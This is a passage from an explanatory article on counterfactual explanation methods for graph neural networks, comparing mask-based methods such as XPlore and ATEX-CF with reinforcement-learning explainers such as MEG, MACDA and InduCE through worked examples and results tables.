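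How often this happens in practice is harder to establish. On the citation network Cora, Zhang and colleagues found that CF-GNNExplainer produced a counterfactual for 54 of 280 correctly classified papers and 76 of 220 misclassified ones. The difference fits their argument, since a correctly classified paper tends to have neighbours on the same topic. They attribute the missing counterfactuals to the limits of deletion, but the random masks in the original test show that CF-GNNExplainer can also miss deletions that would change the prediction, so the Cora figures combine both causes.

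Mask methods that can also add edges, such as the one in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, do not have this restriction. They can also expose errors that deletion would miss. On Tree-Cycles, the method in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) added an edge to a node in a six-node ring, and the classifier then wrongly classified the node as outside the ring.

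### Flips caused by unfamiliar graphs

Deleting edges may also change the label only because the remaining graph is unlike the classifier's training data. Chen and colleagues object that CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and RCExplainer all ignore whether the remaining graph resembles that data. For example, a molecule with a few bonds missing may break the rules of chemistry, and the classifier was not trained on such molecules.

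In the altered three-neighbour example, with contributions of 2, 1 and 1, isolating the node leaves only the bias, which gives it label 0. The label changes because the evidence for label 1 has been removed, even though no neighbour supports label 0.

In the test by Lucic and colleagues, the baseline that removed all of a node's edges flipped the predicted label of 54 per cent of nodes on Tree-Cycles, but of none in motifs. As there are only two labels, these flips must have been from "outside a ring" to "inside a ring". They were errors, because deleting edges can never put a node into a ring. The random masks caused the same error, since they flipped every node in the dataset, including those outside the rings. The check that gave CF-GNNExplainer its 94 per cent on Tree-Cycles could not detect such errors, because it covered only nodes that the classifier had originally placed inside a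 ring.

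## How can mask methods add edges and change features?

A mask method can add edges if it learns a number for every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge. This makes the search much larger, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. The citation network Cora has 5,429 edges but about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are about 674 possible additions for each possible deletion.

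Most of these additions make no sense. In 5-nitroacenaphthene, the molecule from the first section, 17 of the 105 pairs of atoms are already bonded, which leaves 88 possible additions. Each end of a new bond needs a free valence, which an atom can gain by losing a hydrogen. Only seven of the 15 atoms, all carbons, have a hydrogen to lose, and four of the 21 pairs among those seven are already bonded. So 17 additions satisfy the valence rules and 71 break them. Similarly, many of the possible additions in a citation network would make a paper cite one that appeared years later.

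### XPlore: a number for every pair

XPlore, the method in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, modifies CF-GNNExplainer so that gradient descent can reach the missing edges. CF-GNNExplainer computes each entry of the candidate graph as $A'_{ij}=P_{ij}A_{ij}$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial P_{ij}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A'_{ij}}\cdot A_{ij}.$$

For a missing edge $A_{ij}=0$, so the gradient is zero, however much the new edge would help. XPlore swaps the two matrices. The learned matrix $\hat P$ starts as a copy of the adjacency matrix, and a matrix of ones takes the place of $A$, so nothing blocks the gradient any more. A second learned matrix, $\hat N$, holds one number for every entry of the feature matrix. The search then runs as follows:

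1. Set $\hat P$ to $A$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that pairs with the same starting value do not all move together. Set every entry of $\hat N$ to 1.
2. Apply a threshold to $\hat P$ to get a candidate adjacency matrix $A'$, and multiply the features by $\hat N$ entry by entry to get $X'$.
3. Run the classifier on the candidate. If the label has changed and no earlier success was closer to the input, save the candidate.
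4. Update $\hat P$ and $\hat N$ by gradient descent on the loss, and return to step 2.

The loss has the same form as before, with a second distance for the features:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{1}[f(G)=f(G')]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\big(\|A-A'\|+\|X-X'\|\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, the cross-entropy, grows as the classifier's output moves away from the original prediction. The best setting in the paper uses 50 rounds, a step size of 0.1 and $\beta=0.5$.

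As in CF-GNNExplainer, the classifier runs on the thresholded graph, but the gradient calculation ignores the threshold. This technique, called the straight-through estimator, biases the gradient. The paper's convergence proof covers only the relaxed problem, which has no threshold.

In the previous section's example, the node with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 would change label if it gained an edge to a node d with the value −4. With the bias of −0.5, the first node's current score is 3.5 and its probability of label 1 is 0.971, so the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the entry for d is $(1-0.971)\times(-4)=-0.117$. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies this slope by zero, whereas XPlore uses it unchanged. Gradient descent in XPlore therefore raises the entry for d.

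The distance term works against the change, so an edge appears or disappears only if the slope of the prediction term is greater than $\beta$, according to a condition derived in the paper. In the example, $\beta$ would have to be below 0.117, compared with the usual 0.5, because a confident classifier has small gradients.

The starting noise may then matter more than the gradient. The main text counts an edge as present if the sigmoid of its number is at least 0.5, meaning the number is at least zero. Missing edges start at zero plus noise, so about half of them would be present in the first candidate. The code in the paper's appendix instead compares the number itself with 0.5, so almost none of them would be present.

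XPlore can add edges, but it cannot make a zero feature nonzero, because it changes features by multiplying them by the entries of $\hat N$. With gating, a threshold turns each entry into 0 or 1, so a feature is either kept or removed. In the other version, the entries can take any value, so a feature can also be rescaled. For example, a carbon atom with the feature row $(1,0,0)$ can become $(0,0,0)$ or $(0.6,0,0)$, but it cannot become nitrogen, $(0,1,0)$.

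### What XPlore gains, and how large its edits are

XPlore had the highest or joint highest validity on 17 of 18 graph-classification datasets. Its lead over the best other method on each dataset averaged 15.1 percentage points and reached 56 points on BBBP, the blood-brain barrier data. The table separates the contributions of edges and features. AIDS labels compounds by their activity against HIV, and Fingerprint contains fingerprint ridge lines, with each point's position as its features. In the graph-classification version of Tree-Cycles used here, the classifier separates trees from graphs with cycles.

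| Validity (%) | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore, edges only | With gated features | With free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 10.1 | 45.7 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| BBBP | 22.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 79.8 |
| AIDS | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 30.3 |
| Fingerprint | 24.5 | 26.1 | 98.2 | 94.7 |

Adding edges is almost enough on its own to solve Tree-Cycles, as expected when the label depends only on structure. On AIDS and Fingerprint, adding edges hardly helps, and nearly all of the gain comes from changing features.

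On at least eight of the 18 datasets, the average counterfactual had more edits than the input had nodes and edges combined. On Tree-Cycles the ratio was 2.7, or about 150 edits to a graph with 28 nodes and 28 edges. Switching on half of the missing edges would make about 175 edits, so the random start could account for much of this. The random start could not explain the result on Tree-Grid, where the ratio was only 0.25. A reader will learn little from 150 edits about why the classifier chose a label.

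*Beyond Edge Deletion* defends XPlore's large edits because the graphs keep their meaning. It measures the cosine similarity between each input and its counterfactual, averaged over ten methods that turn a graph into a list of numbers, and XPlore scores higher than rivals that make a similar number of edits. On a plot of one of these representations, XPlore's counterfactuals for trees fell among real graphs with cycles, but its counterfactuals for graphs with cycles sometimes fell away from the real trees.

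The baselines in this comparison were also weak. CF² changed the same fraction, 0.491, of every Tree-Cycles graph it flipped, which is what deleting all 27 edges of a 28-node tree would give (27/55). CF-GNNExplainer flipped only trees, and deleting edges from a tree cannot create a cycle, so all of its flips were classifier errors.

For node classification, XPlore can change the whole graph and the features of every node, not just the neighbourhood of the node being explained. Its validity was on average 62 points higher than CF-GNNExplainer's over five datasets, although on one of them, Twitter, the classifier labelled only 3.4 per cent of nodes correctly.

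### Choosing which edges to allow

XPlore leaves plausibility to the user, who can raise or lower the starting value of particular pairs. Other methods restrict the additions before the search begins.

The simplest way to restrict additions is to list the allowed edges in advance. C2Explainer, which Ma, Takigawa and Yamamoto introduced in 2025, learns masks over edges and features together to try to flip the label with few changes. As Villia and colleagues note, it can add only edges from a fixed supergraph, a larger graph that contains the input. If $S$ is the adjacency matrix of the supergraph, the candidate is in effect $P\odot S$. The zeros in $S$ rule out only edges outside the supergraph, whereas the zeros in the input's adjacency matrix stopped CF-GNNExplainer from adding any edges. However, someone has to supply the supergraph, and the search cannot find a counterfactual outside it.

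Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, tested C2Explainer on the Mutagenicity molecules. With the classifier from the C2Explainer paper, it flipped 98 per cent of the predicted labels, and its edits amounted to 8 per cent of the original number of edges. Both figures were far worse with a different classifier.

ATEX-CF, the node-classification method of Zhang and colleagues, takes its candidates from research on adversarial attacks. An attacker also looks for a small change that flips a label, and attacks on graphs mostly add edges, so that field has developed fast ways to pick a few effective ones. ATEX-CF uses an attack called GOttack, which looks at the role a node plays in its surroundings, such as the centre of a star, and proposes links from the target node to nodes in influential roles. Deletions may come from anywhere in the target's neighbourhood,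 up to one step beyond the reach of the classifier's layers. The method then minimises

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\,(\text{number of edits})+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plau}}=\alpha_{\text{deg}}\sum_i\frac{|d'_i-d_i|}{1+d_i}+\alpha_{\text{motif}}\sum_i|c'_i-c_i|.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of connections of node $i$ before the edits, $c_i$ is its clustering coefficient (the share of its neighbour pairs that are joined by an edge), and a prime marks the value after the edits.

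This penalty measures plausibility only by the graph's structure. A new edge adds 0.5 to the first sum for an end node with one connection, but only 0.01 for an end node with 99, so the penalty favours links to hubs. Alice, the rejected loan applicant from the previous section, could win approval by linking to a billionaire, which Zhang and colleagues call implausible. The formula doesn't include wealth, and it would penalise a link to a well-connected billionaire less than a link to someone with few connections. It also doesn't include publication dates, so it can't rule out an old paper citing a new one.

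ATEX-CF gives each candidate edge one number between −1 and 1. A value above 0.5 adds the edge, a value below −0.5 deletes it, and anything in between changes nothing. If more edges qualify than the budget allows, ATEX-CF makes only the edits with the largest absolute values. It updates the numbers with the straight-through estimator. Once the predicted label changes, it tries to undo the least important edits one by one for as long as the new label holds. On Cora, this last step reduced the average number of edits from 1.71 to 1.62 and halved the running time to 3 seconds.

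Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods on six datasets with a budget of five edits. ATEX-CF was among the slower methods, but it came first in 20 of 30 combinations of dataset and measure, with an average rank of 2.4. The next best, CF-GNNExplainer, had an average rank of 4.7. C2Explainer came eighth overall and fifth on success at changing the label.

In a further experiment on Cora, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the additions contribute. They set a limit of 20 on the total edits, counted each deletion as 1, and raised the value counted for each addition step by step. When an addition counts as 21, none fits within the limit.

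| Price of an addition | Misclassification rate | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.78 |

The first and last rows have the same average number of edits, 1.78, but the success rate falls from 70 to 42 per cent without additions. This is cleaner evidence for additions than a comparison between two different methods. However, it does not show that the added edges are informative, because GOttack selects them for their ability to mislead a classifier.

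Villia and colleagues find candidate edges to add through link prediction, the task of guessing which edges are missing from an incomplete network. Their completion-aware framework, DR-CFGNN, handles deletion and addition separately. It first runs SubgraphX, a factual explainer, to find the subgraph that supports the current label, and deletes a few edges from that subgraph only. A trained link predictor then proposes new edges that would complete a pattern typical of the target class.

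The predictor is a GCN that turns each node into a list of numbers $z_i$. To each list the method appends a vector $q_c$ that represents a class $c$, and a small network $\text{MLP}$ estimates the probability of an edge:

$$m_{ij}=\sigma\big(\text{MLP}([z_i, q_c, z_j, q_c])\big).$$

During training, $c$ is the true class of each graph. The method hides real edges from the GCN, and the predictor learns to distinguish them from randomly chosen node pairs without an edge. The objective is the usual binary cross-entropy and doesn't involve the classifier. To explain a new graph, the user sets $c$ to the desired class, and the method selects the missing edges whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. The training data can also encode known constraints, for example by always labelling an impossible bond as a negative case.

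The method then tries random combinations of deletions and additions. It draws the number of edits $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-a(x-b)^4}$, where $b$ is the most likely number and $a$ controls how quickly the probability falls on either side of $b$. With the values of $a$ and $b$ that Villia and colleagues plot, 73 per cent of draws delete exactly one edge, and 97 per cent add two, three or four. This suits cases where deleting one edge is enough to break a pattern but building another takes several. In their tests on synthetic and real data, both two-class and multi-class, DR-CFGNN did better on a range of measures than earlier explainers that can both add and remove edges.

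### From relaxed numbers back to a real graph

For molecules, adding and deleting edges is not enough, because a chemist may also replace an atom or turn a single bond into a double one. Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, add learned changes to the features where XPlore multiplies, so a zero can become something else. Their edge mask can still only delete. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edges}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}},$$

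where $\alpha$ sets the relative price of the two kinds of edit and may change during the search. On the citation network CiteSeer, COMBINEX flipped every label, against 11 per cent for CF-GNNExplainer. It did so with practically no changes to the edges, and a version restricted to features also flipped every label while changing about 0.1 per cent of the feature entries. The joint search had in practice become a search over features.

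*Unified counterfactual explainer for graph neural networks* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2026) presents UCExplainer, which also changes the attributes of edges, such as bond types. The method optimises all three kinds of change together and looks for the smallest combination that flips the label. The user can restrict values to a given range and exclude particular nodes, edges or features from the search.

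This freedom creates a problem that is milder for edge masks. An atom's row should contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but adding small learned changes seldom produces such a row. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to its score for nitrogen and −3 for carbon, and assigns label 1 if the total is positive. A nitrogen atom, $(0,1,0)$, scores 2. The search raises the carbon entry to 0.8, which gives $(0.8,1,0)$ and a score of $2-2.4=-0.4$, so the label flips. But no atom is both 0.8 carbon and fully nitrogen. Keeping only the largest entry turns the row back into $(0,1,0)$, which restores the input molecule with its score of 2 and original label.

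Bechtoldt and Bender found that UCExplainer returned such rows, with several active entries, for both atoms and bonds. They therefore converted every method's output into a real graph before scoring it. They kept the type with the largest entry for each atom and bond, applied a threshold of 0.5 to each soft edge, and ran the classifier again. After this conversion, UCExplainer flipped the prediction of a classifier that reads bond types for 26 per cent of Mutagenicity molecules. It never added or removed a bond, so all the flips came from changes to atom and bond types.

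Edges need the same treatment. COMBINEX multiplies each edge by the sigmoid of a number that starts at 1, so every edge in the relaxed graph has a weight of 0.73 before the search changes anything. A label that flips on this graph may flip back once the threshold restores the edges to full weight. Giorgi and colleagues write that they build the final counterfactual from the thresholded matrices, but their pseudocode tests and saves the relaxed ones. XPlore and ATEX-CF avoid this problem for edges because they apply the threshold and test the result in every round. XPlore's free features remain relaxed, however. If an atom's row has changed from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0.6,0,0)$, converting it back to a single atom type gives carbon again, so the edit disappears.

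Even a valid set of edges may not specify a molecule. C2Explainer and XPlore record only whether two atoms share a bond, so the bonds they add have no type. Bechtoldt and Bender made all these bonds single, the most common type in their data and the least likely to break a valence rule.

### Gradients instead of a generator

XPlore, C2Explainer, ATEX-CF and UCExplainer optimise separately for each instance, so they need no trained generator. Bechtoldt and Bender, whose own method needs a trained generator, concede that masks are still better where no such generator exists or where training one is too hard.

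COMBINEX took 7.7 seconds per explanation on CiteSeer with 500 rounds, compared with 46 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. It was faster because it stores one number per edge instead of a full matrix. A method that considers every possible added edge cannot save space this way, because it needs a number for each pair of nodes.

All of these methods except DR-CFGNN also need the classifier's gradients, and so need access to its internal calculations. DR-CFGNN uses only the classifier's predictions, both in SubgraphX and when it checks the finished candidates. The gradient-based methods can't be used with a classifier that runs on someone else's server and returns only predictions.

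## How does a reinforcement-learning agent search for a counterfactual?

A reinforcement-learning agent makes one complete edit, runs the classifier on the new graph and uses the resulting score to learn which edits to choose. Unlike most mask methods, it can explain a classifier that returns only predictions, because it does not need the classifier's gradients.

### Editing as a decision process

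The agent's task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making choices one after another. It has three main parts:

- The state is the current graph $G_t$, which starts as the input graph $G_0$.
- An action $a_t$ is one edit, such as deleting an edge or adding an atom, and turns $G_t$ into $G_{t+1}$.
- The reward $r_t$ is a number that combines the classifier's response to $G_{t+1}$ with the similarity between $G_{t+1}$ and the input.

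An episode is a sequence of edits from the input to a stopping point. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next edit, to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and lower values give later rewards less weight.

The agent learns from the rewards for edges that are fully present or fully absent, whereas a mask method requires fractional edges to compute a gradient. Gradient descent still trains the agent's neural network, but without differentiating through the graph or the classifier. The network outputs either a predicted reward for each edit or the probability of choosing it. Both outputs vary smoothly with the network's parameters, although the edits do not, and the reward is treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

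### MEG: chemically valid edits

Numeroso and Bacciu introduced MEG, the Molecular Explanation Generator, in *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals* (2020), and described it in full in *MEG* (2021). MEG's agent can add an atom and bond it to an existing one, add or strengthen a bond, weaken or remove a bond, or leave the molecule unchanged. According to *CLEAR* (2022), MEG enumerates all the valid edits at each step. It discards any edit that would break a chemical rule, such as a valence limit.

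For 5-nitroacenaphthene, this list has fewer than 100 entries if the agent may add only carbon, nitrogen or oxygen. Five of the molecule's carbons have one replaceable hydrogen each, and two have two each, so the agent can attach an atom by a single bond in 21 ways and by a double bond in six. The 17 new bonds counted in the previous section bring the total to 44, and the possible changes to existing bonds make up the rest.

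MEG takes its action set from MolDQN, a method that Zhou and colleagues developed for designing molecules. It also uses the same learning algorithm, double Q-learning. A network with four linear layers estimates $Q(G,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after making edit $a$ in graph $G$. If the edit produces $G'$ and earns the reward $r$, training moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}\big(G',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(G',a')\big).$$

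The current network picks the best next edit, and an older copy of the network, $Q_{\text{old}}$, estimates its value. If one network did both, it would tend to pick edits whose values it had overestimated, and the errors would build up. During training the agent usually makes the edit with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one in case a better edit has been underestimated.

In their experiments, Numeroso and Bacciu end each episode after a single edit to keep the counterfactuals close to the input. There is no next edit to rate, so the second term disappears and $Q$ predicts only the immediate reward. Running the classifier once on every valid edit would give the exact rewards without training an agent. For 5-nitroacenaphthene, that takes fewer than 100 runs, while MEG trains for 3,000 epochs. Learning has a clearer advantage in longer episodes, because 80 options at each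 step give 512,000 possible sequences of three edits.

### Weighing lost probability against similarity

For a classifier, MEG's reward is

$$r=-\alpha\,p_y(G')+(1-\alpha)\,K(G,G'),$$

where $y$ is the original label, $K$ measures similarity and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Adding $\alpha$ to every reward does not change which edit is best, and it turns the first term into $\alpha\,(1-p_y(G'))$. The reward is then a weighted average of similarity and lost probability, the probability that the classifier no longer gives to the original label.

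The table applies this version to invented edits of a molecule with two possible labels.

| Edit | Probability of original label | Similarity | Reward at $\alpha=0.5$ | Reward at $\alpha=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.715 | 0.609 |
| None | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.335 |

Edit B ranks higher at $\alpha=0.5$ because it changes the molecule less, while edit A ranks higher at $\alpha=0.7$ because it lowers the probability more. The ranking switches at about $\alpha=0.55$, so a modest change in the weight can change the explanation.

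Edit C scores higher than A at $\alpha=0.5$, but it is not a counterfactual because the original label still has a probability of 0.55. As with the mask methods' soft losses, the label therefore needs a separate check, and a poorly chosen weight can favour the unchanged input. Here, the unchanged input scores higher than both A and B when $\alpha<1/6$. Numeroso and Bacciu prevent the agent from choosing it in their experiments by removing the "no change" action.

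The similarity $K$ can be computed from the molecules' fingerprints or from the classifier's embeddings of them. A fingerprint is a list of zeros and ones that records which small fragments a molecule contains. Tanimoto similarity compares two fingerprints by dividing the number of fragments the molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If the original has 20 fragments, the edited molecule has 22 and they share 16, the similarity is $16/(20+22-16)=0.62$. A single edit can alter many overlapping fragments, so this measure may fall sharply after a small change. The embedding-based alternative is the cosine of the angle between the two molecules' embeddings.

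Numeroso and Bacciu settled on a weighted average of the two measures, which raised the scores of counterfactuals for pentachlorophenol, a pesticide. In the 2020 paper, which used Tanimoto similarity alone for this molecule, the three best counterfactuals scored between 0.28 and 0.31. In the 2021 paper, the same three scored 0.63 or 0.64.

The cosine term in the average needs embeddings from inside the classifier, so only the Tanimoto version would work with a model on someone else's server. Numeroso and Bacciu nevertheless conclude that MEG works with any graph network because it uses only inputs and outputs.

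MEG can also explain a model that predicts a quantity. The first part of the reward is then the size of the change in the prediction, multiplied by −1 if the change brings the prediction closer to the original molecule's true value. This penalizes edits that only cancel the model's error.

### What MEG found

Numeroso and Bacciu tested MEG on Tox21, which labels 1,756 molecules as toxic or non-toxic, and on ESOL, which gives the solubility of 1,129 compounds in water. The Tox21 classifier was right for 77 per cent of test molecules. MEG produced ten candidates for each test molecule. The paper presents the best ones for five molecules but reports no success rate for the whole test set.

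One of the five was a non-toxic molecule that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 0.99. Adding a nitrogen atom, removing a carbon atom or attaching a carbon by a double bond each made the classifier label it toxic, again with a probability of 0.99. Adding one carbon to a toxic molecule made the classifier label it non-toxic with a probability of 0.93. A chemist would have to judge whether such a small change could remove the toxicity. If it could not, the counterfactual has exposed a dangerous error in the classifier.

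Removing the oxygen atom from pentachlorophenol lowered the predicted solubility from −4.01 to −5.93 on a logarithmic scale, a drop by a factor of about 80. This suggests that the oxygen matters to the prediction, although GNNExplainer, the factual method, had not marked it as important.

Numeroso and Bacciu go further with two other pesticides, suggesting that the model may be untrustworthy because sulphur appears to have opposite effects in them. Removing a sulphur atom from phosalone lowered the predicted solubility, and so did adding one to thiofanox. But the effect of an atom can depend on where it sits in the molecule, so the two predictions don't necessarily conflict. Measuring the solubilities of the edited molecules would show whether the predictions are correct.

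### The cost of retraining for each molecule

MEG runs a new optimisation for each molecule, so the training command in Numeroso and Bacciu's published code takes the index of a single sample. Prado-Romero and colleagues found that MEG took an average of 91 seconds per molecule on the BBBP dataset.

A version of MEG adapted to graphs other than molecules can add or remove an edge between any two nodes. On synthetic graphs with 32 nodes, the agent had 496 possible edits at each step, and finding an explanation took 272 seconds. On brain-scan graphs with 116 nodes, it had 6,670 possible edits, and the search did not converge within two days. The agent could make more than one edit, and its results on the 32-node graphs were about 160 edits away from the input, which is too far to be a useful explanation.

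A search without any training can be faster. MMACE, described in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2022), randomly changes a text encoding of the molecule in which every string represents a valid structure. In the same survey, it took 31 seconds per BBBP molecule and about 1,220 calls to the classifier. It found a counterfactual for 40 per cent of the molecules, compared with 51 per cent for MEG, but needed 11 edits on average, compared with MEG's 269.

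### MACDA: editing a drug and a protein together

Some models take two inputs, and a change to one may matter only in combination with a change to the other. *Counterfactual Explanation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Drug Target Prediction* (Nguyen, Quinn and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Its method, MACDA, has one agent for each input. The drug agent uses the MolDQN edits. The protein agent replaces one amino acid with alanine, a small amino acid that biologists use in experiments to test how much a position contributes.

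The reward isolates the effect of making both changes at once. Let $\Delta(D',P')$ be the absolute change in predicted binding when the edited drug $D'$ meets the edited protein $P'$. The joint effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}}=\Delta(D',P')-\Delta(D',P)-\Delta(D,P').$$

Suppose a drug edit alone changes the prediction by 0.10, a protein edit alone changes it by 0.05, and the two together change it by 0.25. Their joint effect is 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. Another pair of edits might cause changes of 0.30 and 0.20 separately and 0.40 together. This pair changes the prediction more, but its joint effect is −0.10, so MACDA ranks the first pair higher.

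If the effects of the two edits simply added up, the joint effect could not be positive, because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. A positive joint effect is therefore evidence that the two edits interact in their effect on the model's output. A negative joint effect is harder to interpret because it can occur without any interaction. For example, independent effects of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out and give a joint effect of −0.4.

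The full reward adds drug similarity, weighted by 0.05, and protein similarity, weighted by 0.01. It also reverses the sign of the combined change if the edits strengthen the binding, since the aim is to find the parts that hold the drug and protein together.

Both agents learn by an actor-critic method. Each has a policy network (the actor) that chooses an edit and a $Q$ network (the critic) that rates it. The rating determines how the actor is updated. In MACDA, each critic also receives information about the other agent's state and action. The best drug edit depends on which amino acid the protein agent replaces, so the value of a drug edit would change for reasons that a critic given only the drug could not detect.

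Nguyen and colleagues tested MACDA on 50 drugs from the Davis dataset, each paired with ABL1, a protein that leukaemia drugs target. They kept the ten best counterfactuals for each pair. One baseline searched for drug edits and protein edits separately, then combined the best of each. Another, MA-MEG, used two MEG agents that shared the reward but learned independently. The last column of the table gives a standard drug-likeness score, which was 0.437 for the original drugs.

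| Method | Joint effect | Drug similarity | Drug-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | −0.0085 | 0.921 | 0.405 |
| MA-MEG | 0.0178 | 0.927 | 0.409 |
| MACDA | 0.0254 | 0.921 | 0.406 |
| MACDA with drug-likeness in the reward | 0.0224 | 0.948 | 0.459 |

The separate lists have a negative average, which supports searching over both inputs together. MACDA's joint effect is 43 per cent larger than MA-MEG's, but all the effects are tiny in absolute terms. The model predicts binding on a logarithmic scale, where 0.0254 corresponds to a change of about 6 per cent in the dissociation constant, the usual measure of binding strength.

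As in MEG, each episode lasts one step, but MACDA has more reason to learn which edits to make instead of testing them all. The protein sequence has 1,000 positions, so with 100 possible drug edits there would be 100,000 pairs to test. MACDA trained for 10,000 episodes.

The positions that MACDA replaced most often were mainly at or near known binding sites of drugs such as nilotinib and imatinib. In the best counterfactuals for nilotinib, the agents changed both a ring that carries a trifluoromethyl group and the amino acid at position 286, and the crystal structure shows a hydrogen bond between the two. This agreement with known binding is encouraging, but Nguyen and colleagues chose nilotinib because the model's prediction for it was especially accurate. They also don't compare the frequently replaced positions with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much of the agreement is due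 to chance.

### InduCE: one policy for many nodes

MEG and MACDA start again for each input. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, by Verma, Armgaan and colleagues, presents InduCE, which explains node classification. InduCE trains one policy on many nodes and then applies it to nodes it has not seen. Verma and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of edits is NP-hard, so producing correct answers to learn from would take too much computation, and they use rewards instead.

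For every node within four steps of the target node, the state includes the node's original features, number of connections and predicted label, and the classifier's uncertainty about that label. The agent can delete any edge in this neighbourhood or add an edge between the target and another node in it. Since every new edge must touch the target, the number of possible additions grows linearly with the number of nodes rather than quadratically.

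A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give to each neighbour, turns the state into a score for every edit. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. InduCE trains this policy by policy gradients, which rest on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid G)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid G)$ is the probability of choosing edit $a$, and $R$ is the discounted reward that follows. Only the probability has to be differentiable. Suppose two possible edits have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.5. The agent picks the first and earns a reward of 1. The slope of $\log\pi$ is 0.5 with respect to the first edit's score and −0.5 with respect to the second's, so a step of size 0.1 moves the scores to 0.05 and −0.05. The probability of the first edit rises to 0.525. With a reward of −1, it would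 fall to 0.475.

InduCE's reward increases as the node's label loses probability and as the number of edits falls. The method subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that only better-than-average edits become more likely. Each episode ends when the label flips or after 15 edits. The shared policy worked best with a discount of 0.4, which favours short solutions because a reward two edits later counts for only 0.16 of its value. InduCE explains a new node without further training by repeatedly making the most probable edit.

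Verma and colleagues also tested a version that trains a separate policy for each node, and ran both versions again without edge additions. All the test nodes belonged to motifs. Each cell of the table gives validity, followed by the average number of edits.

| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 51%, 1.05 | 90%, 1.37 | 63%, 1.31 |
| InduCE, one policy per node | 100%, 1.01 | 100%, 1.02 | 100%, 1.30 |
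| The same, deletions only | 100%, 1.40 | 100%, 1.24 | 93%, 1.42 |
| InduCE, shared policy | 100%, 2.31 | 100%, 4.67 | 97%, 4.37 |
| The same, deletions only | 64%, 1.67 | 84%, 6.38 | 59%, 3.37 |

The shared policy finds a counterfactual for nearly every node, but it makes two to five times as many edits as a policy trained for that node alone. Its edits are also less precise on BA-Shapes, where only 64 per cent fall inside the motif, compared with 96 per cent for CF-GNNExplainer. On the other two datasets, its share is above 90 per cent.

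In return, the shared policy is fast. It explained the whole Tree-Cycles test set in 4.4 seconds, while CF-GNNExplainer took 1,296 seconds, about 300 times as long. It was 135 times as fast on Tree-Grid and 58 times as fast on BA-Shapes. These times exclude training the policy. Training a separate policy for each node removes much of the benefit, and on BA-Shapes it took 6,546 seconds, longer than CF-GNNExplainer.

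Without additions, the shared policy's validity drops by 16 to 38 percentage points. The nodes where it failed also had counterfactuals by deletion, because random deletion again flipped every label. Additions evidently make a short solution easier to find, especially for a policy that must work on many nodes.

Allowing edge additions does not help every method. Verma and colleagues extended CF-GNNExplainer by letting its mask replace the adjacency matrix. Its validity fell to zero on both tree datasets, and on BA-Shapes it made 6,315 edits per node. They argue that a mask changes all edges at once and cannot measure what each edit contributes, whereas an agent receives feedback after every step. However, XPlore also replaces the adjacency matrix with a learned one and found counterfactuals far more often in its own tests, so the failure may be partly due to how they set up the extension.

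### Where the shared policy fails

The synthetic graphs suit a shared policy because they repeat the same motif dozens of times. The shared policy did much worse on real networks. On a network of Amazon products, it flipped the labels of 7 per cent of nodes, while policies trained separately for each node flipped 46.5 per cent. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, the shared policy flipped 21 per cent and the separate policies flipped 100 per cent.

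The per-node policies on ogbn-arxiv never needed more than one edit, so every paper had a one-edit counterfactual. The shared policy missed most of these counterfactuals, possibly because it was trained on only ten papers from each of the 40 subject areas. Still, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² ran out of memory on this network and produced no counterfactuals.

The choice of inputs to the policy also affects validity. On BA-Shapes, InduCE reached 82 per cent validity with the original node features alone. Adding the classifier's uncertainty lowered it to 32 per cent, while adding the number of connections and the predicted label raised it to 99 per cent. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of graph would have to find a good combination by trial and error.

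### Hard rules and many classifier calls

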